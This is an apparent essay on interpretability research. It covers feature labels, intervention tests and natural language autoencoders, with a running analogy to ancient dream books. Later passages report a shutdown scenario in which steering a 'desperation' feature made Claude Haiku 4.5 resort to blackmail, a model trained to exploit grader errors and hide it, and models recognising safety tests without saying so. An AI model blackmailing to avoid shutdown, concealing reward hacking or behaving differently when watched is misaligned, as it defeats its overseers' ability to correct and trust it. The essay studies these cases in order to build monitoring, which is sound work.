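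The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape they share. He also blames the network's design for some of the confusion. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% of them are with later improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data.

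A V shape may explain why the neuron responds to both cats and cars, but a shared feature found after the fact needs a control. Artemidorus could connect a broken staff with paralysis, and a determined observer might find a shape shared by almost any two objects. Researchers could draw pairs of objects at random and count how often people find an equally convincing shape. They could also show the network plain V shapes, and cats and cars from angles that hide the V. If the neuron responds only when the V is visible, "V shape" should replace "cats and cars" as the label.

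Other researchers doubt the larger claim. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) answer the old objection differently, by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron adds the word "John" to the output. An automatic label based on the activating texts does not mention "John".

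In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. But a neuron could still add one concept in legal texts and an unrelated one in recipes without ever adding both together, and a single short label for it would then be wrong. The result therefore supports labelling what a neuron does in a given context more than it supports a fixed list with one meaning for each neuron.

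Cammarata's claim is closer to such a list. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) summarises it as saying that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if we count positive and negative activations separately. The post does not test this figure. It measures how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its predictions almost as good. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron had a good label, explaining one prediction of a large model would mean reading a great many labels.

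Neurons have a clear advantage over SAE features in repeatability, because a trained model's neurons are fixed, while training a new SAE on the same model may produce different features. But retraining the model from another seed could produce different neurons, and in BERT, annotators saw patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons. Neuron labels therefore need the same baselines as SAE labels, including the neurons of an untrained network and random directions in the trained one.

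## Intervention tests: changing a feature and watching the output

A label that beats every baseline may still describe only when a feature is active. To find out what the feature does, researchers change its activation, rerun the network on the same text and compare the outputs.

Dream books have no counterpart to this test. A network can process the same sentence twice, with and without the edit, but an interpreter could not add an egg to a client's dream, change nothing else about the night, and compare the month that followed with the month the client would have had otherwise. He might have talked about eggs at bedtime to a random half of a town's people, but the talk could have affected them in other ways, and each person would still have lived through the month only once.

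Planting an egg in a dream might not have been a fair test of the dream book's entry, which could treat the dream only as a sign. Red spots are a good sign of measles, even though painting them on a healthy child doesn't cause the disease. Similarly, if changing a feature doesn't have the predicted effect on the output, a label that describes only which texts activate the feature could still be correct, but a label that describes what the feature does would be wrong.

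### Ablation, steering and replacement

Ablation removes a feature by setting its activation to zero, or sometimes to its average. Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of the feature's direction. Replacement gives the feature the activation it had on another text. (Some researchers also edit activations by rewriting a verbal description of them.)

When changing an SAE feature, a researcher has to be careful not to change anything else, because the SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly. Suppose the real activation is h = (3, 1.5), and the SAE rebuilds it as (2.8, 1) from two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The error, e, is the difference, (0.2, 0.5). If the researcher ablates the first feature and gives the network the rebuilt activation, (0, 1), the network loses both the feature and the error, and either loss could explain a change in the output.

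Lamsiyah and colleagues give a formula that keeps the error:

h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' − z)

Here z is the original list of feature activations and z' is the edited one. In the example, h' is (0.2, 1.5), which differs from h only by the ablated feature. If the researcher edits nothing, the network gets exactly its original activation back.

The network might never produce an activation like h' by itself. Raising a feature to ten times its usual strength may disrupt the network in ways that have little to do with the feature's normal role. Researchers can check for this by making an equally large change in a random direction, using only values that occur on real texts, and measuring outputs that the edit shouldn't change. A lack of effect is also ambiguous, because the network may have another way to reach the same answer.

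### From Austin to Sacramento

The best-known success is an experiment by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it produced "Austin". The model might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or through a memorised direct link between Dallas and Austin.

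To find features, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that approximates what the network's neurons compute. This one had 30 million features. The researchers labelled the relevant ones from example texts and grouped those with similar meanings, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effect of any edit.

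They first inhibited each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original values. The model named other state capitals when they inhibited "Dallas", and gave completions that were not capitals when they inhibited "say a capital".

They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of "California" features. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

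If the "Texas" features had responded to, say, large southern cities, there would have been no reason to expect the capital of California. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, value the experiment because it could have refuted the explanation. To estimate roughly how strong this evidence is, suppose a meaningless edit would have produced one of the other 49 state capitals at random. Success would then multiply the odds in favour of the labels by 49. The true factor is probably lower, because the researchers took the "California" features from a prompt whose answer was Sacramento, and those features might promote that word directly.

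Lindsey and colleagues put the features that promote "Sacramento" in a separate group, which makes this less likely. A stricter test would be to make the same swap in a question about the state's largest city, where the answer should become Los Angeles.

Another of their experiments tested whether the position of an edit matters. Claude had written a couplet ending in "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break before the second line. When the researchers lowered these features and raised one for "green", the probability of the last word changed only if they made the edit at the line break. A crude disturbance of the network would probably have had some effect at other positions too.

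These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found evidence of a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one, so "Texas" is only part of the explanation.

The transcoder is another source of uncertainty, because the edited features belong to it and not to Claude. Some of the effects on other features follow automatically from how the researchers make the edits, so the researchers give most weight to Claude's answers. Šekrst and Geld agree that relying on these answers keeps the test partly independent of the transcoder. If the transcoder misrepresented Claude's computation, predictions based on it about Claude's answers would tend to fail.

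### Labels that did not predict effects

An earlier test of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons had gone much worse. Huang and colleagues first found that the highest-scoring labels often failed to match the neurons' activations. They then tested whether the network used the labelled neurons to represent the concepts in their labels.

Suppose a neuron is labelled "years", and the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. Researchers can then give the neuron the value it had when the model processed 2000. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now output 2001. Huang and colleagues ran tests of this kind for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together covered about 80,000 of the labels. The tasks included converting miles into kilometres and naming a country's capital.

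For each concept, they chose the neurons whose relevant labels scored best and replaced those neurons' activations. They did the same with randomly chosen neurons, and with neurons that were active on the relevant words and inactive on others. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as the random ones. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than neurons chosen by their activations.

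The comparison suggests that the labels were a poor guide to which neurons mattered, but it doesn't show that every label was false. A neuron could respond only to years and still contribute too little for its removal to have a noticeable effect. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour as expected, and even the best selections needed hundreds of neurons.

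One might expect SAE features to do better than neurons. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six sparsity levels. They compared each SAE's average detection score with how well its features steered the model.

In the steering test, they added a feature's direction while the model answered ordinary requests. If the label was "cake", for example, the model was supposed to work cake into its answer. A judge gave marks from 0 to 2 for including the concept (C), following the request (I) and writing fluently (F). The final score was the harmonic mean of the three:

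3/(1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer marked 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. A 0 on any of the three marks makes the whole score 0, so a model can't do well by just repeating "cake".

Wang and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure whether SAEs with better labels, as judged by detection score, also steer better. If there are no ties, tau is the share of pairs in which the SAE with the better detection score also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. They found a tau of 0.298, so the SAE with the better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The relationship was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with a tau of 0.54, and there was no reliable relationship for SAEs with about 160 or more active features per token.

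To find features that steer well, they then amplified each one and measured the change in the model's confidence about its next token. Selecting features this way more than doubled the average steering score in all three models, though the best average was only 0.40 out of 2. Among the selected features, tau fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This is good evidence against choosing an SAE for steering by its detection scores alone. The fall in tau doesn't show that the selected features had bad labels, because the detection scores still covered each SAE's features in general, while the new steering scores covered only the selected ones. Comparing the detection and steering scores of the same individual features would test the labels more directly.

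### Two features for green

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that look almost the same but have different effects. Both are active on the word "green" in similar contexts, and both directly promote words related to green. Both were also active when researchers asked a model the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other had no effect.

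The difference became clearer when the researchers looked at which later features each of the two promotes or suppresses. The feature with no effect was connected to features for hex codes, the strings that programmers use to specify colours. The other was connected to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green".

From this, the researchers predicted that if the first feature concerns green as a hex code, inhibiting it should affect the answer to a question that asks for one. When they asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting the feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). The label "green" fairly described when both features were active, but it left out how they differed.

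To see whether this works more generally, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when they inhibited it. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features from most to least likely to be that one. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and guessing would average 0.5.

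| Information given to Claude | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and directly promoted words | 0.446 |
| Examples and downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the top-activating examples, the usual basis for a label, Claude did little better than guessing. Information about downstream connections helped, but Claude still often chose the wrong feature. Ten groups is a small sample, and the researchers chose groups in which the features looked alike, so Claude would probably score higher on features picked at random. Anthropic describes the work as preliminary.

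### Why association is not enough

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why this problem is so general. Researchers often find features by measuring how strongly their activations correlate with some behaviour on ordinary texts. But an edit can change activations in ways that ordinary texts don't. Two networks could give the same outputs on every observed text and still respond differently to the edit, and no score calculated from those texts could distinguish them.

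Suppose two numbers inside a network are equal on every ordinary text, and the output is a copy of the second. The first number then predicts the output perfectly on those texts. Someone who relied on that association would expect raising the first number by 1 to raise the output by 1, but the output wouldn't change. Ordinary texts wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the two numbers are equal on all of them.

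Google's Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their main results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

The broader comparison covered four language models and 11 tasks, including recalling facts and doing arithmetic. It tested two ways of predicting whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the probability of the right answer. The first was a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the association between the feature and the output. The second was the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when the activation changes very slightly.

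The gradient got the direction right in 91% to 97% of cases with an effect, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe's figures are below 50% partly because the researchers counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe read activations only at the last token, and many features were active only on earlier ones.

The gradient takes little compute because one backward pass through the network gives it for every feature on a given text. It is less reliable for large edits. When Guo and colleagues steered features at five times their maximum observed activation, the gradient's prediction was badly off for most of them. A researcher could use the gradient to choose promising features, but would still need to make the edit to know its effect.

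### An edit that uses a different route

A successful edit can also be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that has three internal units and copies its input to its output. Units 1 and 3 each receive the input, while unit 2 is always zero. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so unit 1 has no effect on it.

The input therefore normally affects the output through unit 3. If the input is 1 and a researcher sets unit 3 to the value it has when the input is 5, the output becomes 5, as expected.

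Now suppose the researcher leaves unit 3 unchanged and replaces the first activation's component along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which points equally towards units 1 and 2. The activations are (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5. Their components along v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, which differ by 4/√2. Adding 4/√2 times v, or (2, 2, 0), to the first activation gives (3, 2, 1).

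| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, no edit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5, no edit | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, unit 3 replaced | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, replacement along v | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last edit produces the right output without changing the unit that normally carries the input. It takes the difference between the inputs from unit 1, which doesn't affect the output, and writes it into unit 2, which the network never uses. The label "represents the input" for v would pass both a prediction test and an intervention test, even though it would be wrong about how the network works.

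Makelov and colleagues found what they regard as the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives milk to somebody. The right answer is "Mary". They searched one layer's neurons for a direction that carried the order of the two names. Replacing the activations along the best direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47% on average, but replacing the whole layer's activations increased that preference by 8%.

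A large effect from one direction is suspicious when the whole layer has almost none. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that the network's next step does not use, the effect fell from 47% to 13.5%. They also found a direction in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. Replacement along that direction reduced the preference by 141%, so the model usually came to prefer the wrong name. Removing the unused part of this direction made little difference.

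Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these effects illusions. They point out that the test also flags unit 3 in the small network. Removing the part of unit 3's direction that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and replacement along this shorter direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

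We can't settle this with the small network, though. Its output is a single number, so after the removal both v and unit 3's direction point the same way, towards (0, 2, 1). If we restore that direction to length 1, replacement along it gives an output of 5, and the test flags neither. If we leave both directions shortened, the test flags both.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The edit changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a network often share a task, so an edit that consistently removes half the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. The contrast with the whole layer and with the residual stream seems to me the stronger evidence.

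A feature label here could mean that editing the direction changes the answer as if the names had swapped places, or that the network normally uses the direction to track the names. The first claim can be true even if the second is false, and it may be enough for someone who only wants to control the model. Explaining the model's answer requires the second. Makelov and colleagues suggest that a similar detour explains why researchers can sometimes change a fact in a model by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

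Intervention tests also depend on what researchers count as a feature. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the rules for translating between them can be arbitrarily complicated. This resembles the dream interpreter who can always find a reading that fits. Treating features as directions rules out most of these translations, but it relies on an assumption about how networks store information that may not always hold.

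### Simpler methods and unknown concepts

For practical purposes, an SAE has to compete with simpler methods, such as difference in means, which needs only two sets of texts. To make a model answer in French, a researcher takes its average activation on French texts, subtracts its average activation on other texts, and adds the result to its activations while it writes.

Lamsiyah and colleagues report a comparison from CLaS-Bench, a test of controlling which language a model writes in. Difference in means scored 84.5 when applied directly to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and 42.3 when applied to SAE features. The score reflects both whether the model used the right language and whether its answer was relevant. SAEs were available for only some layers, and the two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. Still, a user who only wanted answers in French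 would have had little reason to choose the SAE.

The results for classifying text are more mixed. Some studies found that classifiers using SAE features outperformed those using ordinary activations from the last token. In a 2025 study by Kantamneni and others, which Lamsiyah and colleagues also discuss, the SAE's advantage shrank when the ordinary classifier could combine information from all the tokens too. At least part of the advantage had come from comparing the SAE with a classifier limited to the last token.

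The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the method. In another study in the survey, the same kind of SAE edit raised a model's score for recognising sentiment by 37 points with one prompt and by 3 with another. A single impressive steering result is therefore a poor guide to how well steering will work elsewhere.

These comparisons all start with a concept the researcher already has in mind. Difference in means can't find a concept nobody has thought to collect examples of. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Peng and others to support using SAEs to look for such concepts, and recommend trying simpler methods first when the concept is known. An SAE's features can lead a researcher to questions they would not otherwise have asked, even if many of the features' labels need correcting.

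When Anthropic's researchers audited Claude Haiku 4.5, they found several features that seemed to concern desperation and tested them in a fictional scenario where an AI could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The model usually recognised the test and refused to take part. Only one of the features made it resort to blackmail when raised. The features had similar top-activating examples, but only that one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than just discussing it.

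## Reconstruction tests: recovering a network's state from a description

The two features for "green" had almost the same label but different effects, and even a better label might not capture how a feature's role varies between texts. Some researchers have therefore given up the fixed list. They use a language model to write a new description of each activation, then check the description by trying to rebuild the activation from it.

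### From activation to English and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built tools of this kind for three of Anthropic's Claude models. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation, inserted where a word would normally go, and produces a few short passages of English. The reconstructor takes only those passages and produces a list of numbers, ĥ, meant to be as close as possible to the original activation, h.

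Both copies learn from the squared distance between the two lists, ‖h − ĥ‖². Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this distance for the descriptions it receives. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with a smaller error more likely. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²)/(average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. As with SAEs, always returning h̄ scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The Claude NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

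This formula does not require readable text, and a verbalizer that starts as a plain copy of the model writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore gave the verbalizer and the reconstructor a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. The warm start alone usually gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4.

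In the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned from the summaries. If p is the current probability of each possible next token and q is its probability after the warm start, the penalty is Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when p and q are equal for every token.

In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a hidden code in runs with the warm start. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

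### Identifying a state without explaining it

A readable description with a good score may still be wrong about what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description with two parts. One lists the apologetic words that trigger the activation, and the other gives its purpose as helping the model break bad news gently. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If someone replaced the second with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction, ĥ.

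Šekrst and Geld call the first part identifying and the second characterizing, and argue that reconstruction tests only the first. They compare the verbalizer to a witness who describes a suspect well enough for the police to pick him out. The witness's account of what the suspect did that night is a separate claim that nobody has checked.

Suppose the verbalizer wrote "Texas" wherever it should have written "California", and the reverse, and the reconstructor had learned the same swap. The reconstructor would recover every activation just as accurately as before, although every description that mentioned either state would be false. Only the warm start and the penalty discourage such a swap, by tying the words to Claude Opus 4.5's summaries. But those summaries were guesses about what a model would be using, so the NLA could learn their mistakes.

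Šekrst and Geld go slightly too far when they conclude that the score is "completely insensitive" to the characterizing part. If an activation contains information about what the model will do next, a correct claim about this can improve the reconstruction, but so can a fairly good guess.

Suppose 70% of the variance in a set of activations comes from the topic of the text, and 30% from which of two equally likely plans the model has. A description that conveys the topic perfectly and leaves out the plan scores 0.70. Now suppose the description also names a plan, correctly 80% of the time. The reconstructor does best by going 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the way from the midpoint to the named plan, which removes 0.6², or 36%, of the remaining variance. The score rises to 0.81, even though one description in five now contains a false claim.

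This may help explain why false claims persisted in the Claude NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer's descriptions contained false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and that this rate stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records included a specific set of royal annals that the passage did not mention.

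When they deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than losing a false one. But losing a false claim related to the text also did more damage than losing an unrelated one, which Šekrst and Geld take as a sign that the score rewards closeness, not truth. The differences were too noisy to verify individual claims. The deleted claims were also all about the text, so the results provide no evidence about claims describing an activation's purpose.

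*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post, rates descriptions as plausible or implausible because nobody knows the true explanation of an activation. For example, calling a baking recipe a text about dogs would be implausible. Training reduced plausibility from 21% to 7.6% in autoencoders that started with plausible descriptions, and raised it only from 0.08% to 0.7% in those that started with implausible ones.

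Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, found that on five tests with known answers, descriptions became more informative during training, though some gains were small. On one test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The post does not settle whether its results would hold at a larger scale, so both findings may be right.

### The rabbit, the mouse and the Russian answers

Besides measuring reconstruction, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the effect of editing a description. They returned to the couplet in which Claude seems to choose its rhyme before writing the second line, this time using Opus 4.6. At the line break, the verbalizer's description included "rabbit" as the likely ending, along with scraps of verse that were not in the prompt. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran the original and edited descriptions through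 the reconstructor, and added a multiple of the difference between the two outputs to the real activation.

The edit worked about half the time. Once the added vector was at least half as long as the activation, "rabbit" endings disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. Some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

A couplet about grabbing a carrot would rarely end in "mouse" otherwise, so this is good evidence that the edited direction affects the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the activation held a plan because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, a vector made from the word "mouse" may just promote that word. When they replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently in Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research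 had located the planning, so the researchers may have edited the wrong layer of Opus.

Another experiment edited the descriptions without naming the answer. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the states reconstructed from the original and edited versions. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did.

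Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the activation to the choice, but not that the activation is a belief about rewards. It could equally represent the instructions, or a tendency to produce a particular output. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it in the public version of the model.

The most useful result came from a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the language of the answer well before the answer began, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, they mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

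The researchers guessed that some training examples combined a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data. The guess could easily have been wrong, and the evidence that confirmed it doesn't depend on the NLA. This shows that the descriptions can lead researchers to a real cause, though not that every sentence in them was true. To learn how often such leads are right, researchers would also have to count the ones that failed, which the collectors of fulfilled dreams never did.

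### When there is nothing to check against

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to read the descriptions for themes, distrust specific details and confirm important findings by other methods. Šekrst and Geld think this advice is sound in the cases that need it least. Researchers can look for faulty training data to confirm a finding, but they can't directly observe whether a model has recognised a safety test without mentioning it.

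To measure such recognition, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions from 50 random points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned in its own output that it was being tested. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards representing a test and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

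Some internal state clearly tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that it could represent artificial wording or the format of a benchmark rather than a belief that a test is under way. The only two flagged coding sessions support their caution. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure had apparently picked up the topic of testing.

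In another experiment, researchers trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about errors in the systems that grade a model's answers, then taught it to exploit those errors and conceal that it was doing so. Because they knew the cause of the model's behavior, they could check whether AI agents identified it correctly. Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help. Their features covered single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

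However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had built this NLA from the altered model, so the verbalizer's parameters already contained the planted knowledge, and its descriptions could have come partly from them instead of from the activation. But descriptions from NLAs for a later layer did not mention the grading errors, which suggests that the activations mattered too. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an unaltered Haiku 3.5 would help separate the two sources. Anyone who treats the text as a description of the activation needs to know which source it came from, though an auditor might not.

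### From a dream book to an interpreter

Replacing feature labels with an NLA is like consulting a skilled interpreter instead of a dream book. Artemidorus wanted interpreters to learn about the dreamer before giving a meaning, and a verbalizer can likewise use everything in the activation at once. It could describe "green" as the name of a colour in one text and as part of a hex code in another.

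A label such as "legal contracts" has the same meaning for every text, so researchers can calculate its precision and recall. An NLA's description applies to only one activation, so showing that it is false does not show that the description of the next activation is false. The verbalizer's output is also partly random, so it can produce different descriptions of the same activation.

Researchers can still record how often the verbalizer is right, as Cicero's runners could have done with their interpreters. This is easy for claims about the text, which anyone can check against it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were true more often than specific details, and that claims recurring at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Recurrence is useful, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the same verbalizer wrote all the descriptions and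 nearby activations probably have a lot in common.

Šekrst and Geld want users to see the error rate for checkable claims and to treat it as a minimum for claims that nobody can check. They would also show the identifying and characterizing parts of a description separately, and test a sample of the characterizing parts by intervention. A researcher could edit one claim, as with the rabbit, and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction stays the same, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If it changes, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether the output changes as the claim predicts.

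This seems a sensible use of the reconstructor because it turns a description of one moment into a prediction that can fail. But the test would need some calibration first, because if an edit works only half the time even in a favourable case like the couplet, one failed edit is weak evidence against a claim.

### How far Anthropic trusts the descriptions

Jack Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into parts. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

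A model's written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect activations directly, as NLAs do. These methods can catch some problems that reading a model's output would miss, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

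NLAs also take a lot of compute to run. They produce about 500 tokens of description for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. For longer transcripts, someone has to choose which activations to describe, and a small sample can miss important ones. In a blackmail test, the 50 sampled descriptions revealed awareness of the test less often than the model's own written output did.
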